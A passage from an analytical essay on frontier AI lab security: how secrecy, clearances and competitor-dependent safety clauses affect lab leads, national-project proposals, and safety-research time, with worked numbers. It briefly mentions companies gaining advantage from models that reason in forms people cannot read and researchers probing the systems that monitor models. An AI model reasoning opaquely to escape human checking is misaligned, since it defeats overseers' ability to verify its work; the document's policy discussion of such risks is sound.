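A common rule wouldn't slow every lab equally. The more foreign researchers a lab employed, the more clearances would hurt it. If the rule slowed the leader by 12% and its competitor by 8%, the leader would lose its two-month lead in a little over four years. A lab that expected to be slowed more than its competitors would have a good reason to lobby against the rule.

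*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) includes a more cynical explanation from a former OpenAI researcher. He guessed that the company's leaders know China has probably penetrated it, but expect at most a mild penalty for bad security, whereas they would lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind. He said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and not all of the other interviewees shared his view. But a lab's leaders could reach the same decision without cynicism, just from the numbers in the table.

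Labs do have some incentives to adopt tight security. If the government eventually restricts frontier research to one trusted company, a lab that can already work under tight security has a better chance of being chosen. That could be worth much more than two months of lead, but only to a lab that expects the government to step in. The government could also pay some of the cost. Harris and Harris want it to support, and possibly subsidize, tools that make research under very high security less cumbersome. This seems sensible, since much of the benefit goes to the country.

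### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The largest labs have written policies that let them relax their safeguards, including security, if competitors lack similar safeguards. Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in force in 2025, the company could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had said it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change.

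Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the government for regulation.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. It released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), rewrote it completely in February 2026, and had reached version 3.3 by May. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safety and security measures needed at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would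 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the main change as the end of a promise not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else had done so first. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

Each of these clauses is defensible, because a careful lab that stops may not make anyone much safer if a reckless competitor is going ahead anyway. But if every lab's policy has such a clause, the least careful lab can lower the standard for all the labs.

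The same clauses could also keep the standard high if each lab believed that the others were complying. But a lab can't easily prove how secure it is, and its competitors can reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Outside evaluators with access to several labs might be able to vouch for each one's security, although METR's staff at Anthropic are there to assess risks from AI systems, not the lab's security.

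A lab would need even more confidence that its competitors would do the same before adopting the strictest security, because it would lose more by acting alone. In 2025 the labs' published plans mostly stopped at level 3 or 4 of RAND's older scale for securing model weights, even for very powerful systems. Anthropic said it would eventually protect its weights against states, but hadn't yet specified how. No lab seems likely to adopt level 5 by itself unless the government pays for it or requires it of everyone.

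### What labs learn from one another

A secrecy rule for all labs would preserve their ranking, but it would also stop them from learning from each other. The slowdown estimates given earlier don't include this loss. If American labs get some of their ideas from gossip and competitors' former employees, cutting off those sources would slow every lab, including the leader.

Suppose each lab gets 10% of its progress from other labs' leaks. Rules that slowed each lab's own research by 5% and stopped half of these leaks would reduce its total speed by 9.5%. That is just under the 10% slowdown that stopping half the leakage can justify against a Chinese rival moving at 80% of the leader's speed. If the rules stopped every leak between labs, the total slowdown would be 14.5%.

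The leader presumably learns less from its competitors than they learn from it. But a lab can lead overall and still be behind in some areas, such as making models cheaper to run. The philosopher Bostrom also points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that labs without trade secrets would duplicate less of each other's work.

Bostrom thought secrecy would make hiring harder too, since talented young researchers want to publish and build a reputation. This was a more serious problem in 2017, when Google and Facebook regularly presented their latest work at conferences. The leading labs have since largely stopped publishing their advances but still attract very good people, perhaps because they pay so well and have the most computing power.

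### Pooling the labs in one project

Putting the labs' researchers in a single project could let them keep exchanging ideas while shutting out foreign rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a version in which the US government directly controls the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work). The government might not have to nationalize anything, because the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defense and control the supply of essential materials and services. If the project took all the computing power suitable for training frontier models, nobody else could train one.

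*A small observation about the AI arms race* notes that if labs keep their secrets well, combining their insights might produce a much better model than any one lab could. If each of three labs had three months' worth of insights that the other two lacked, and the insights combined perfectly, pooling them would move each lab forward by six months. That would make up for a 25% slowdown lasting two years. Real insights overlap and don't always work together, so the actual gain would be smaller, but the joint project would also have all three labs' chips.

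But a sudden jump of several months is a danger for anyone who wants time to make AI safe. The better the labs had kept their secrets from each other, the bigger the jump would be, and the labs would be most likely to cooperate when AGI was already close.

Harris and Harris, who interviewed over 100 specialists about how a national project might work, write that falling behind China because security protocols slow American researchers is just as bad as falling behind because China steals their work. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs are foreign-born, and that many of the staff are Chinese nationals. A national project would have to exclude many of these people or find a way to clear them. Harris and Harris suggest expanding a program that lets national laboratories hire foreigners and give them limited access.

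They would also put the research in new buildings far from big cities, where eavesdropping is harder. Some researchers wouldn't want to move there and live under surveillance. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would go anyway because they see the work as a calling. This may be true of the people they met, but someone who can get a similar job at a San Francisco lab can easily refuse. The project might therefore have to close the private labs to get their staff.

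Pooling also puts all the secrets in one place. If three separate labs each had a 30% chance of losing everything to a spy, the chance that all three did would be under 3%. The project could reduce its risk by dividing its staff into compartments, but that would block the exchange of ideas that pooling was meant to allow. The Manhattan Project was a single national project, yet two groups at Columbia University couldn't tell each other what they knew.

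The most serious objection may be that a single project would give whoever ran it control of the most powerful AI systems, with no competitor to limit what they did. Harris and Harris think it would need controls comparable to the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked. Such controls would take time to design, and a government that set up the project in a hurry might not have them ready.

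### How much safety research the months allow

For people who value a lead mainly as time for safety research, its worth depends on how much of that research the lab gets done while it pauses.

If secrecy raises the lead from four months to six but safety research runs at 60% of its normal speed, the lab gets 3.6 months of work done during the pause. Without secrecy it would have done four. In general, if secrecy raises the lead from g₀ to g₁, it increases the amount of safety work done during the pause only if it slows that work by less than

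1 − g₀/g₁

The limit is 33% for a lead that grows from four months to six and 20% for one that grows from four to five.

This still overstates the benefit of secrecy, because the rules also slow safety research before the pause. Suppose a lab is 24 months of normal work away from a dangerous model, and secrecy slows its progress toward that model by 5%. It reaches the model after a little over 25 months and pauses for six. With safety research at 60% of normal speed, the lab completes less than 19 months' worth by the end of the pause. Without secrecy, it would have completed 28 months' worth, including four months during the pause. Secrecy would lead to more safety research only if it slowed that research by no more than about 10%.

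Some of the early work probably matters less, since researchers do it on weaker models. A lab could also exempt work that doesn't need its latest model. If half of the safety research continued at full speed and the rest at 40%, a six-month pause would produce 4.2 months of work, slightly more than the original four.

Safety research may slow more than other research at a secure lab. This is uncertain, but an employee of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, made a plausible argument for it in a personal post. The safety research that looks most promising if powerful AI arrives soon depends on wide access to the latest model, and a secure lab has to restrict that access. Researchers need it to try different kinds of safety training on the most capable model and to look for holes in the systems that monitor it, because nobody has a theory of AI behavior good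 enough to replace these experiments.

Tight security would also limit the data researchers can take out of an experiment, because the data might reveal too much about the weights. This would particularly hurt interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Researchers also couldn't freely use the newest models as assistants until they trusted those models. That would become a large loss once the models were as good at research as people.

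The post contains no measurements, and much of its argument also applies to capabilities research, since developers need the latest model to improve it. But the draft SL5 rules described earlier would make it hard to look inside a protected model and quickly change an experiment, so the concern seems well founded for at least some kinds of safety work.

The author still thinks labs should accept this burden, and calls it minimal for a company whose technology could cause extreme harm. Without good security, an attacker could steal or sabotage a dangerous model. Even an incomplete defense would leave fewer groups able to do so.

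But the author doesn't think security is enough. Even if nobody could steal anything from the leader, other companies would probably build comparable systems within a year or so. That time would be valuable only if somebody used it, and the author thinks the most likely way is for the US government to stop other American companies from developing more advanced systems.

A few months may also be worth nothing or a great deal, depending on what the lab needs to finish. If a safety method takes five months to develop, extending the lead from four months to six gives the lab enough time to finish it, but extending the lead from one month to three would not help by itself.

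The slowdown can be a benefit if every lab accepts it. A 10% slowdown turns 24 months of work into almost 27, which gives the world nearly three more months to prepare. A government that worried more about the technology than about China might want that delay even if secrecy protected no secrets.

### The case for openness

Secrecy may also make powerful AI more dangerous by keeping outsiders from spotting mistakes. Kokotajlo, who used to think openness would encourage a reckless race, explains why he changed his mind in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that by default, a lab would keep AGI secret for months while using it to build something stronger. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings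 to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably end up wrongly believing its system was safe. If the system were safe, the same few people would have unprecedented power. The secrecy might also fail against the rival that matters most. He expects China to find out through spying, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Under his proposal, the public would know what the latest systems can do and see the company's argument that they are safe. The company would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, but would keep the weights secret. He accepts that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but thinks most of this wouldn't help them race faster. A lab could do nearly everything he proposes and still hide its training recipes, so his argument is mainly against secrecy about capabilities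 and risks.

The AI Futures Project went further in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but think they can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

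Under their "Plan A", the two countries regulate AI development together and make nearly all research public. Anyone could see the training code and run experiments on the newest models. The weights would stay inside data centers that could send out only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would record everything that left. At that rate, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy.

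The plan would give companies less reason to race, because a company couldn't keep a discovery for itself. For example, many researchers want models to keep reasoning in ordinary language so that people can check the reasoning. But a company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, so each has a reason to work on one before its competitors do. That reason would mostly disappear if every company could immediately copy the result. Similarly, in Gan's model of competing labs, described earlier, all the labs slow down when every lab publishes at once.

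Public research would also help the people who check the labs. A METR researcher writes in Planned Obsolescence that evaluators have to justify in advance how each piece of information they want to publish bears on risk. They couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the researcher compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

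The researcher admits that under full transparency, companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects evaluators will probably have to settle for something more limited, such as audits by outsiders who work inside the labs.

Withholding research may not protect very much, though. The AI Futures Project, whose members say they aren't security experts, roughly estimates that secret projects would get 67% of algorithmic progress if nearly all research were public, 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary but could go home, and 14% if researchers had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with anyone outside.

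If these proportions also applied to a rival, the security boundary would stop 30% of what full openness gives away, and confinement would stop 79%. Against a rival at 80% of the leader's speed, they would justify slowdowns of up to 6% and 16% respectively. Confining researchers would very likely slow a lab by more than 16%.

### Why a close race may be worse

The main reply is that openness helps rivals catch up, and a close race leaves no time for caution. Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and a lab's goals was probably good, but that publishing code and scientific results could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived. A lab might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

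To put his point in numbers, suppose the last stage of development takes 12 months at full speed. A lab that is two months ahead can accept safety measures that slow it by up to 14% and still finish first. With a six-month lead, it can accept a 33% slowdown, and with an 18-month lead, 60%. Any slowdown from secrecy counts toward the same limit. If secrecy slowed the lab with the six-month lead by 25%, safety measures could reduce its remaining speed by only 11% before it lost its lead, unless secrecy also lengthened that lead.

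Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about countries. He thinks that with a lead of one or two years, America could spend an extra six months on safety during takeoff, while a lead of one or two months would mean a frantic arms race with no time for that. He also worries that China would skip precautions an American project would take. If he is right, an extra month of lead might be worth having even if keeping it requires large sacrifices.

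But he compares a two-month lead with a two-year lead, and secrecy alone couldn't turn the first into the second. In the earlier example of a continuing race, secrecy that halved leakage would eventually raise a four-month lead to only eight months, even if it didn't slow the lab down.

Kokotajlo answers that the race is already happening, and rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever the leader publishes. Rivals probably will try about as hard either way, but a lab that is working as hard as it can will still advance faster if it can use training recipes the leader has published.

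Plan A deals with this by having both governments limit how fast companies improve their algorithms, so it is a poor argument for publishing without an agreement. Publication is also hard to reverse. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, everyone would still have the algorithms. Some critics of the plan would rather restrict sensitive research to people with clearances, because this would slow progress. Kokotajlo says he is open to stricter rules if they become politically possible, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

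But an agreement could gain far more time than secrecy. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, say it aims for roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. In the takeoff example, secrecy preserved 2.4 months of lead on average. If it also made a ten-year agreement two percentage points less likely, it would lose an average of 2.4 months of agreed delay. A month of lead and a month of agreed delay aren't interchangeable, though, and nobody knows whether secrecy at the labs would affect such negotiations. It could make them harder, because each government would need to see what the other's labs were doing.
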